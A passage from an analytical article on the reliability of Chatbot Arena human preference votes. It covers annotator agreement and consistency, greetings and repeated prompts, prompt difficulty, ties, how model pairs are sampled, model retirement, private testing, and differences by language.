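Surge AI, a company that sells annotation, was much more critical of voters and disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as big. The company didn't explain how it chose the 500 votes or who judged them. Its figure is also hard to believe as an error rate. If every battle had a winner, voters choosing at random would disagree with an expert only 50% of the time, and random votes could not have produced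 GPT-4-Turbo's 81% win rate.

### Agreement beyond chance

People who compare chatbot answers often agree about 80% of the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported roughly this level, and *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% on 300 pairs of answers. But raw agreement can be high simply because one answer usually wins.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Let $P_o$ be the share of annotator pairs who gave the same verdict, averaged over all items, and let $P_e$ be the agreement to expect if everyone gave verdicts at random in the overall proportions. Then

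$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. If two verdicts are equally common and annotators agree 60% of the time, kappa is 0.2. Cohen's kappa is a similar measure for two annotators that lets each have their own proportions of verdicts.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference to the LMSYS results. Two people who picked GPT-4-Turbo at random, as often as the two experts did, would agree about 79% of the time in the Llama battles and 76% in the GPT-3.5 battles. Ignoring ties, the experts actually agreed 89.8% and 79.4% of the time, which gives kappas of roughly 0.5 and 0.16. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, given how often they both preferred GPT-4-Turbo.

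Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, measured agreement under conditions that should have ruled out carelessness. They recruited four computer-science undergraduates who were keen on the subject, gave them clear guidelines and unlimited time, and let them ask questions. The students rated answers to open-ended prompts, such as "How can the education system be improved?", on thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style.

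Comparing four pairs of models on five dimensions gave 20 kappas. They ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged 0.06, which would mean about 53% agreement if there were two equally common verdicts. The lowest and highest values were both for reasoning, where one might have hoped for a shared standard.

Arena voters choose a winner instead of rating separate qualities. Zhao, Rush and Goyal thought that rating separate qualities was the better-defined task, and they point to earlier work that also found low agreement on overall choices. But two readers can disagree about which essay has the clearer thesis and still agree on which essay they prefer. Their prompts were also deliberately subjective, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

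*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found moderate agreement when annotators compared whole answers. Five people judged 120 pairs and reached 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers had dropped a sixth annotator, who agreed less with the others. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68. Dropping ties, as many tests of predictors do, therefore removes much of the disagreement.

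Researchers can also raise agreement by leaving contested pairs out of the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. For the older HelpSteer2 data, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports only 0.389 after restoring the pairs that the published version omits because annotators disagreed too much. Better annotators may account for part of the difference, but a predictor tested only on the pairs that were kept would face an easier task than one tested on all of them.

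### Asking the same person twice

Even a chance-corrected agreement rate can't distinguish careless votes from differences in taste. In one hypothetical group, all voters have the same preferences but click the wrong button a quarter of the time. In another, voters never misclick but split 75–25 on every pair. Two voters from the same group agree 62.5% of the time in both cases, but a predictor of considered preferences should give the favourite 100% in the first group and 75% in the second.

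Repeating the question would distinguish the careful voters, who would give the same answer every time, from the careless ones, who would do so only 62.5% of the time.

On SciArena, Zhao and colleagues had experts judge some battles again at least two weeks later. The experts repeated their verdicts 94% of the time but agreed with a colleague in a similar field only 82% of the time. If experts disagreed only because their own verdicts were inconsistent, two experts would also have agreed about 94% of the time, so most of their disagreement must come from stable differences of opinion. In the humanities and social sciences, experts agreed with each other least (78%) and with themselves most (96%), which is what differences in taste would produce. Each discipline had only 100 battles, though, and each expert had received an hour of training.

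*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found much less consistency among paid online participants. Like Arena visitors, they judged replies to their own requests, which were taken from their ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on the participant's personal information. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

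If each person had a fixed preference and sometimes voted against it by accident, the paid participants' repeat rate of 68% would mean that one vote in five was wrong. For SciArena's experts, the error rate would be about 3%. The estimate for the paid participants comes from only ten people, and it may be too high because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change of mind. The error rate of Arena's anonymous visitors could plausibly be anywhere between those of these two groups.

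*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for inconsistency in existing data by comparing the scores each person gave to similar answers to similar prompts. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these comparisons. This is weaker evidence than having people rate the same answer twice, since two answers to similar prompts can differ in quality.

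Consistency is also a limited test of judgment, because someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either will be perfectly consistent. In the *TaP* study, language models that labelled the same pairs agreed more than 90% of the time, so they evidently shared a standard, though it could have been the wrong one.

### What annotators disagree about

Reading the contested answers gives some idea of why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues studied HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, and MultiPref, which has four. They looked for pairs where annotators preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. The contested pairs made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref. They listed causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each data set, then three of the researchers independently sorted another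 50 from each to check the categories. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
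| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One user told two models to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One introduced itself as a server and the other printed a command prompt. Either response could be what the user wanted. Disagreements about safety depend more on values. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model rejected the idea and the other listed methods.

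Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not error. The table only partly supports this, because the causes come from reading the answers, not from asking the annotators. Reading the answers can't show whether someone clicked at random. If an annotator chose at random between a long answer and a short one, the disagreement would probably be recorded as a difference of taste about length. The annotators also had instructions and a set task, unlike Arena's visitors.

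Tracking individual annotators can provide better evidence of taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared writing by models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their overall agreement was close to chance (alpha = 0.07), but one annotator favoured the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most questions, while another chose them for overall preference only 37% of the time. If all seven had been choosing at random, each should have been near 50%, though with so few annotators the pattern is only suggestive.

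### Error or information

Surge AI treats the gap between voters and experts simply as voter error. It argues that voters skim and that no statistical adjustment can fix votes from people who are "not even trying". LMSYS also attributes most of the gap to mistakes but considers the votes good enough to rank models.

Others object to calling disagreement noise. Zhao, Rush and Goyal accept that careless votes do damage but defend the seemingly arbitrary votes that people cast in good faith on open-ended questions. If leading models do equally well on much of what people ask, split votes are evidence of that, and a leaderboard should reflect it. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the usual agreement measures on the grounds that subjective choices about code have no correct answer.

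Disagreement is more worth predicting when it follows a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on every annotator's vote, were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Reward models they trained to predict a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

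This shows that disagreement is partly predictable from the text, but it doesn't prove that the predictable part comes from differences in taste. If voters skim long answers, a model can learn to predict split votes on them even though the splits come from carelessness.

Disagreement is also a bigger problem for predicting individual votes than for building leaderboards. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts comparing research ideas agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, though a chance-corrected measure that gives ties half credit was about 0.6, higher than the raw figure suggests. Yet leaderboards built from random halves of the experts had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full leaderboard. Averaging over many votes removed most of the random variation, but it would not have removed a bias that the experts shared. *Whose Gold?* (2026) likewise found that the choice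 of annotator pool makes a large difference to individual items, and that small leaderboards conceal this difference. A preference predictor has to forecast individual battles, so it can't rely on errors cancelling out.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, argues that people often construct their preferences during the task, whereas both sides assume that voters already have preferences to report. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page displayed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. On this view, some votes are neither mistakes nor expressions of a settled taste, because the voter had no firm preference before voting.

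The experiment doesn't show how many people would have voted differently a second time, because the explanation page displayed only one answer, and a person can forget its wording and still make the same choice again. Repeat votes test this better and suggest that Wu's account fits some voters more than others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their slight preferences 59% of the time, which is close to what one would expect if they had no settled view. SciArena's experts repeated their votes 94% of the time, well above that level.

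## Greetings, repeated prompts and easy questions in the vote data

A visitor who types "hi" usually gets two equally good answers and so has little reason to prefer either. Greetings like this don't dominate Arena's votes, though a common complaint is that they do. Arena identified 2.1% of prompts as some form of "hi", in any language, which is about 7,500 of 355,575 battles.

A larger figure from May 2024 seems to contradict this. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) noticed in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* that many first-time visitors send a greeting such as "hello". They took the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 and mostly greetings, and kept at most 25 occurrences of each. This removed 8.6% of all votes.

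The 2.1% counts only greetings, while the 8.6% counts surplus copies of any very common prompt. The 8.6% also comes from an earlier period, when greetings may have been more frequent. Li, Chiang and Dunlap didn't publish a breakdown of the thousand prompts, but their numbers give a rough upper limit of about 11% for the share of votes that were on greetings before the cap. That is the 8.6% plus the roughly 25,000 votes the cap left on these prompts, out of a total of around a million.

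Greetings are the most repeated prompts on Arena, but they make up a small share of its votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. Of these, 115,020, or 9.1%, were on prompts marked in the data as very common. When LMSYS sorted the site's early prompts into 600 topics, the largest topic held about 1% of them, though greetings in different languages could have ended up in different topics. Arena also thins out greetings before it calculates the rankings.

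### Other repeated prompts

Greetings are only one source of repetition. To measure the rest, Arena turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. Arena's staff chose this threshold by reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from an earlier day.

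Arena also compared each prompt with all earlier ones, including those from the same day. Its report gives 65% as the share of prompts that had been seen before, and a few lines later as the share that were new. Only the second fits the report's other figures, so about a third of prompts resembled an earlier one. Arena says most repeats came on the same day, and 60% of those same-day repeats came from the same user. If 35% of prompts were repeats, roughly 80% of the prompts left after removing the same-user repeats would be new, as Arena reports. If 65% were repeats, that share would be below 60%.

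Many of these repeats come from visitors who ask a question, vote, and then put the same question to two new models. Arena welcomes this because one person applies the same standard to several pairs of models. This makes the comparisons more consistent, but the repeated votes, like those from long sessions, aren't independent opinions.

Visitors also try to catch models out with test questions such as "how many r's are in strawberry" and "what is bigger, 9.11 or 9.8". These are short and often repeated, like greetings, but they can separate models very well. If one model counts three r's and the other counts two, most voters will pick the first. Once every model answers correctly, the question is about as uninformative as "hi". The frequency of test questions also varies over time. Prompt freshness fell sharply in the week of August 8, 2024, when an update to GPT-4o came out, and many of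 the top prompts that week were versions of the strawberry question. A new model's early votes therefore probably contain more of these puzzles than its later ones.

Repeated prompts make it harder to test a predictor fairly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to one developer's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing exact and near-exact duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in the worst month. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. If researchers split such data at random, copies of the same question end up in both the training and the test votes. A predictor can then learn which models fail the strawberry question and get credit for it in the test without learning anything about new questions. Splitting by date would reduce the problem but not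 remove it, because some prompts recur from one month to the next.

Repeated prompts are less of a problem in the data that Arena releases, because Arena usually removes duplicates first. This may be why prompts almost never recur in the 2025 release of 140,000 conversations.

Repeated prompts seem to matter less for rankings. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* looked at battles between Meta's Llama 3 70B and five leading rivals in the spring of 2024. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, and removing them changed Llama 3's win rate against each rival by at most 1.4 percentage points. However, all five win rates were already close to 50%, so extra random votes would barely change them. A pair of models with a more lopsided win rate would have been a better test, because random votes would have moved it further toward 50%.

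### How Arena scores difficulty

Greetings are the extreme case of a wider problem, since plenty of longer prompts are also easy. To find the difficult ones, Li, Chiang and Dunlap had a language model, Llama 3 70B, check more than a million Arena prompts against seven yes-or-no criteria:

- specificity (the prompt asks for a specific output)
- domain knowledge
- complexity (several components, variables or levels of reasoning)
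- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

The hardness score is the number of criteria that a prompt meets. Their examples give a feel for the scale:

| Prompt | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| "hello" | 0 |
| "what is cake" | 1 |
| "How to pickup a girl?" | 2 |
| Ten sentences that end with the word "apple" | 3 |
| A hydroponic nutrient solution for lettuce, with exact amounts | 6 |
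| A Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud | 7 |

About 20% of prompts met six or more criteria, and these make up Arena's "Hard Prompts" leaderboard. Specificity, domain knowledge and real-world application were the most common criteria, while complexity and problem-solving were relatively rare. In a smaller sample of about 3,500 battles from the Llama 3 analysis, about 27% of prompts were hard.

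Chen and colleagues selected English prompts from one-question conversations that had no tag for complexity, problem-solving, code or maths. These "easy" prompts received 314,486 votes, or 44% of the English votes in their data, which makes them many times more common than greetings. However, this definition also includes requests for poems and stories, where answers can differ a lot.

The score describes what a prompt asks for, not how often models fail. The strawberry question needs no specialist knowledge and has only one part, yet many models got it wrong. The seven criteria also count equally, so a prompt gains as much from being about the real world as from requiring a proof. The labels are also a model's judgement. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, applying the same criteria to 200 prompts, agreed with the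 majority verdict of three other models 85.6% of the time.

### Why easy prompts reveal little about skill

If two models answer a prompt about equally well, the voter will either call a tie or pick a winner for some minor reason. Suppose this happens on a share $e$ of prompts, where each model is equally likely to win, and that on all other prompts voters prefer A with probability $p$. The recorded share for A is then

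$$p_{\text{rec}} = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e}{2}$$

This is the earlier formula for random flips, with $\eta = e/2$. Having 10% of prompts decided by coin flip has exactly the same effect on a leaderboard as having 10% of voters click at random.

Greetings alone have a tiny effect on ratings. If model A wins 70% of the time on other prompts, and votes on greetings are coin flips that make up 2.1% of the total, its recorded share falls to 69.6% and its rating lead falls from 147 points to 144. The lead would fall to 115 if 20% of votes were coin flips, and to 79 if 44% were. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many of the easy prompts really behave like coin flips.

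Coin-flip prompts are easier for a prompt-only predictor to handle than careless voters, because it can recognise a greeting and forecast 50% for it while still forecasting 70% for other prompts. It can't tell from the prompt which visitors will click at random.

LMSYS gathered some early evidence on the size of the gaps by comparing GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model from 2023, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4-Turbo judged which answers were better.

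| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Programming games in Python | 96.7% |
| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 86.7% |
| SQL queries | 73.3% |
| Poetry | 66.7% |
| Basic Python | 65.0% |
| Wordplay and linguistic analysis | 58.3% |
| Travel itineraries | 58.3% |
| Film recommendations | 53.3% |

With 30 prompts per topic, the 95% interval for film recommendations runs from about 36% to 71%, so the order of the lower rows means little, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is clear. Basic Python is well below the other programming topics, so the subject alone doesn't make a prompt informative. Both models are long out of date, and today's models might show large gaps on different topics.

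*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for converting these gaps into numbers of votes. A 90% chance of detecting that one model is better requires about $2.63/\delta^2$ votes that name a winner, where $\delta$ is the distance of the true win rate from one half. (This is stricter than the two-standard-error rule used earlier.) That means 48 votes at a win rate of 73.3% and almost 2,400 at 53.3%. If people's preferences matched the LLM judge's, one vote on an SQL query would help tell these two models apart about as much as 49 votes on film recommendations.

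Li, Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern with the hardness criteria. They sampled 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7 and compared three pairs of models, again with an LLM judge. The stronger model's advantage tended to grow with the score. They then built two sets of 250 prompts, one hard and one random, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The hard set clearly separated 86.7% of model pairs, against 75.6% for the random set. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.915 with Arena's English leaderboard, compared with only 0.455 for the random set. The random set still separated three-quarters of the pairs, so its low correlation can't be due only to a shortage of information. On ordinary prompts, the judge may have had clear preferences that differed from those of Arena's voters.

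### Do easy prompts produce more ties?

Human votes give more modest support. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty of 3,000 prompts from Arena battles on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts, where two models can easily arrive at the same answer. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in the data were draws, probably counting "both are bad". If the normal rate is a third, about 46% of votes on the easiest prompts would be draws, and more than half would still name a winner.

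It's harder to find out whether voters choose those winners more or less at random. Chen and colleagues found that voters rejected both answers 11.1% of the time on very common prompts and 17.7% of the time on the rest, which makes sense if greetings are hard to get wrong. They didn't report ordinary ties separately for the common prompts. No one appears to have published a tie rate for greetings alone, either for the 55,000 conversations that LMSYS released for its Kaggle contest or for the 2025 release. There also seems to be no published comparison of the same predictor trained with and without greetings. Claims that greetings badly harm predictors therefore rest on reasoning about how near-random votes affect training. Greetings make up 2% of votes, so by that reasoning the effect should be small.

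Similar answers lead to more ties. In an early experiment with small models, *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) ranked prompts by how much two models' answers differed, using the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Annotators declared up to 54% fewer ties on the fifth of prompts with the most different answers than on a random sample. On Arena, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of votes between two versions of the same model were ties of either kind, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Pairs whose answers used similar wording also tied more often.

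Bakshi and colleagues found that when voters did choose between two versions of a model, their votes were more one-sided than the models' scores implied, and this held after duplicate prompts were removed. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their records against other models implied 60.3%. Two answers can be very similar and still differ in a way that voters notice, so a high tie rate doesn't prove that the remaining votes are random.

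Counting ties as half-wins pulls two models' scores together, which is reasonable if ties mean that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues argue that ties mostly mean that the prompt was easy, because they found almost no link between ties and how close the models' ratings were. When they ignored ties while updating ratings, the ratings predicted later battles slightly better, even though those battles included ties. With a version of the Bradley–Terry model that updates after every vote, accuracy rose by 1.1% in relative terms, and on battles between search tools it rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Dropping the same number of votes at random didn't improve accuracy.

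Lee, by contrast, found that ties are concentrated among pairs of models with nearly even records, as we would expect if ties reflect equal skill. Arena also now fits all votes at once, so the gain from ignoring ties might not carry over to its leaderboard. The evidence gives reason to doubt that every tie means equal skill, but it doesn't justify discarding ties.

### Rankings change on hard prompts

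Removing easy prompts changes the order of the models. If those prompts only added random votes, removing them would widen the gaps between models without changing their order. In May 2024, Llama 3 8B was roughly level with an early version of GPT-4 on Arena's English leaderboard, but it fell well behind on hard English prompts. Claude 3 Opus also overtook Llama 3 70B on the hard prompts. Both rankings used visitors' votes, and a language model only sorted the prompts.

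In an analysis of Llama 3, LMSYS scored the prompts from 1,000 battles between Llama 3 70B and the top three models for difficulty. Voters favoured Llama 3 on the easier prompts, but its win rate fell from the high fifties to the low forties as the prompts got harder. It also won about 60% of the time against the leading models on open-ended creative requests. Its answers were friendlier, more excited and more conversational than its rivals', and these traits were slightly more common in the battles it won, though that doesn't prove they caused the wins.

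A leaderboard that pools these votes gives Llama 3 about a 50% chance of winning on every prompt, which is too low on easy prompts and too high on hard ones.

The order of the models changes with topic as well as difficulty. *Arena Explorer* (Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang) grouped about 52,000 English prompts from the summer of 2024 by topic, after removing duplicates. Claude models did better than Gemini models on programming but worse on creative writing.

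### The case for keeping easy prompts

LMSYS lets visitors ask whatever they like because it wants the votes to reflect real use. People ask chatbots for film recommendations, and if two models are equally good at them, an average over real use should reflect that. A leaderboard of hard prompts would exaggerate the difference most people would notice. Lee similarly advises people who run evaluations to use broad, open-ended prompts to find out how models will do in practice, and a curated set to detect small differences on a limited budget.

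This defence is stronger for film recommendations than for "hello". A newcomer who greets two anonymous chatbots is probably trying out the website, and wouldn't need a ranking of how well models answer greetings. Capping the most common prompts at 25 occurrences, instead of deleting them, is a sensible compromise.

The defence also depends on Arena's mix of prompts resembling the use one cares about. LMSYS warned that its visitors were likely to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The mix also changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of non-English prompts grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. An average over Arena's prompts is the right target for predicting Arena's votes, but a company whose staff mostly write code would need to weight the same votes differently.

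Easy prompts are useful for training routers because cheap and expensive models answer them equally well. A router saves money by sending a request to the cheap model when the expensive one would do no better, and it can learn when that is true only from prompts on which the two perform about equally. RouteLLM's developers nevertheless dropped prompts shorter than 16 characters from their training votes, a rule that removes "hello" and "what is cake" but keeps longer easy questions.

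## Which models are compared with which, and how often

LMArena chooses the two models in each battle. It shows the best models more often because visitors want to use them, and new models more often so that their scores settle quickly. In the site's early days, LMSYS also paired models of similar strength, because close contests take the most votes to decide. LMArena also withdraws older models, which then get no new votes.

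Differences in how often Arena shows each model multiply when models are paired. *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on a sample of 5,864 battles from January to March 2025. In that sample, GPT-4.5 took part in 34 of the 100 battles on February 28, the day after its release, while Claude 3 Opus, then about ten months old, took part in 3 of the 175 on January 17. If Arena picked both models in a battle independently at these rates, two models shown as often as GPT-4.5 would meet about 400 times as often as two shown as rarely as Claude 3 Opus.

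In the released votes that Ameli and colleagues studied, 58% of the possible pairs of models had never been compared, and the rest averaged 398 votes each.

The 2025 release is denser. By Stanford AIMS Lab's count, its 53 models form 1,378 pairs, with an average of 93 votes per pair. Individual pairs could be far from that average because the models weren't all available for the same length of time. LMArena collected the votes between April 17 and July 25, 2025, and one of the Qwen models came out on July 21, so it could be compared under its own name for only a few days.

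### The adaptive sampling rule

LMSYS proposed a rule for choosing pairs by how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about a pair's win rate. The chance of drawing pair $a$ is

$$P(a) \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes the pair already has and $\hat\sigma_a^2$ is the estimated variance of its results. The first term is the current standard error of the win rate, and the second is what it would be after one more vote. An even pair with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up as an even pair with 100.

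The rule also picks closely matched pairs more often, because their results vary more. If the variance is $p(1-p)$, as for a biased coin, a pair that splits 95–5 is 44% as likely to be picked as an even pair with the same number of votes. But as the even pair collects more votes, its chance of being picked falls. In the long run the lopsided pair gets about 72% as many votes as the even one, so the rule would spread votes fairly evenly.

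LMSYS tested the rule in a simulation. It fitted scores to 213,576 real votes, used those scores to generate artificial votes, and counted how many artificial votes it needed to reach a given precision.

| Quantity estimated | Random pairing | Adaptive rule | Votes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of each pair, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Overall scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

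The overall scores gain little because they pool all of a model's battles, whereas a pair's win rate, when estimated without the Bradley–Terry model, depends on that pair's own votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found no evidence that Arena was using this rule in early 2025. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* doesn't mention the rule. It explains that Arena shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for visitors.

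### Why a leaderboard can manage with votes that a predictor can't

LMSYS's scoring method corrects for uneven pairing by weighting each vote by $1/P(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the probability that model pair $a$ is chosen for comparison. A vote on a pair that comes up a twentieth as often counts twenty times as much. This keeps the ranking from depending on which pairs were compared most often, but it also magnifies random errors in votes on rare pairs, and it can't correct for pairs with no votes.

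A router needs many votes on pairs of unequal models, whereas a leaderboard needs few because the better model is already known. Suppose voters prefer an expensive model to a cheap one 90% of the time, and the router has to find the other 10% of prompts, where the cheap model is good enough. If the pair has 93 votes, the cheap model should have about nine wins, spread across all the subjects people ask about. If one vote in ten goes to the wrong model, the cheap model will have about 17 recorded wins, and half of them will be mistakes.

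The router could use votes on other pairs, for instance by grouping models into tiers, as RouteLLM did. That only works if the models in a tier fail on the same kinds of prompt.

As with the barbell network, a test on held-out votes may not reveal the shortage, because those votes include few unequal pairs too.

### Withdrawn models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined a policy under which Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three companies offered a better model at the same price or less. Between March 3 and April 23, 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost no battles, but Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. At least 158 models were therefore effectively dropped without notice.

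LMArena didn't dispute these numbers, and promised to mark retired models and explain its decisions more clearly.

The paper also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were somewhat more likely than proprietary ones to be gone or inactive (88% compared with 80%).

The two sides disagreed more sharply about open models' share of Arena. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% in an early version of the paper because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The version published at NeurIPS estimates that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% of Arena's data, while the top two companies received 20.4% and 19.2%. If all these figures count battles, the 8.8% and 29.7% can be added together, and the total of 38.5% is close to LMArena's number. LMArena explains the large companies' share by saying that they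 often have several of the best models.

Withdrawals matter more when the prompts change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows this with a simulation of four models and two tasks. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task and loses to it 80% of the time on the second. On an equal mix of the two, B should win 55% of the time. But if D is withdrawn while visitors are asking only about the first task, later votes can't change B's 90% win rate against it. In the simulation, the battles moved from mostly the first task to mostly the second, and withdrawing D halfway through changed the order of all four models.

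The simulation uses invented, extreme win rates, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how much it affects the real leaderboard. The mix of prompt languages on Arena did change. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The share in Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena opened a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

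Prompt-only predictors have this problem too. If a model was removed before many people were writing in Russian, the predictor has few Russian votes on it and has to estimate how well the model does in Russian from votes in other languages.

### Private testing

Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names and publish only the version they choose. According to the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one company tested 27 private versions before it released a model that entered the leaderboard in second place. An earlier version of the paper identifies the company as Meta and the model family as Llama 4. Private models count as new, so Arena shows them often, which leaves fewer battles for public models. Arena also appears to remove private battles from the data it releases, so outside researchers can't use those votes to train predictors.

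The paper objects that choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. If a company submits 50 identical copies of a model, luck alone will give some higher scores than others. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error of a score is about 6.3 points, and the paper's formula gives an expected score for the luckiest copy that is 17.7 points too high. That formula is an approximation that overestimates the effect, and the exact figure is about 14. LMArena's own estimate for 50 tests is 11 points. By any of these figures, a model that should win 50% of its battles against a rival would be forecast to win 52% or 53%.

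The larger figures in the dispute depend on the assumption that the versions really differ in quality. LMArena objected to a claim that testing could add more than 100 points, because the claim came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread in quality between versions. The revised simulation gives about 50 points for 20 versions. That figure still depends on the assumed spread, but the paper is right that an advantage from real differences in quality doesn't shrink as votes accumulate.

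LMArena thinks it shouldn't shrink, since a company that picks its best version has a better model to release. For predicting votes on Arena, LMArena has the stronger argument, because a high score is accurate if voters really do prefer the chosen version. The score could still mislead anyone who uses it to predict preferences elsewhere, because the company has selected the version that suits Arena's visitors.

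The paper also reports a real test in which the chatbot company Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its image-reading models. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the scores' confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. The test is therefore good evidence that small differences in rank mean little, but only weak evidence that Arena's procedure is flawed.

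LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It published its testing rules in March 2024, and says that any company may test as many models as its capacity allows. Cohere itself tested nine in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. For companies that test more than ten models at once, LMArena promised to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

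The two sides also disagree about how much companies gain from the prompts and votes they collect on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a small model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, when Arena data made up 70% of its final training. LMArena pointed out that the test used 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes. The NeurIPS abstract now specifies that the gain was on that test. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, where the same model's score went from 66.5% to 65.9%.

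### Differences by language

Uneven coverage is worse within individual languages. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed votes from the 2025 release covering 52 models and 116 languages. They used 89,193 votes that named a winner and 19,375 ties, and left out votes that both answers were bad. An equal split would give each language about 940 votes, fewer than one for each of the 1,326 pairs of models. English has far more than an equal share, so the other languages average even fewer.

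They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 more to groups of votes defined by language, language family, task type, or a combination of these. They conclude that the single ranking is largely misleading because it averages over groups with conflicting preferences, and that preferences differ mainly by language.

The claim that even the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 53%, is based on an incorrect conversion of scores to probabilities. On the live leaderboard in May 2026, 50 points separated first place from fiftieth. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means a 57% chance of winning. By the two-standard-error rule, about 200 direct votes would be enough to establish such a preference.

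The claim also doesn't fit the data the paper analysed. The best models are close to each other, but the paper's table puts first and fiftieth place 268 points apart, and with only 52 models in the data, the top 50 is nearly all of them. A 268-point lead means an 82% chance of winning on the standard scale, or 66% by the paper's own conversion.

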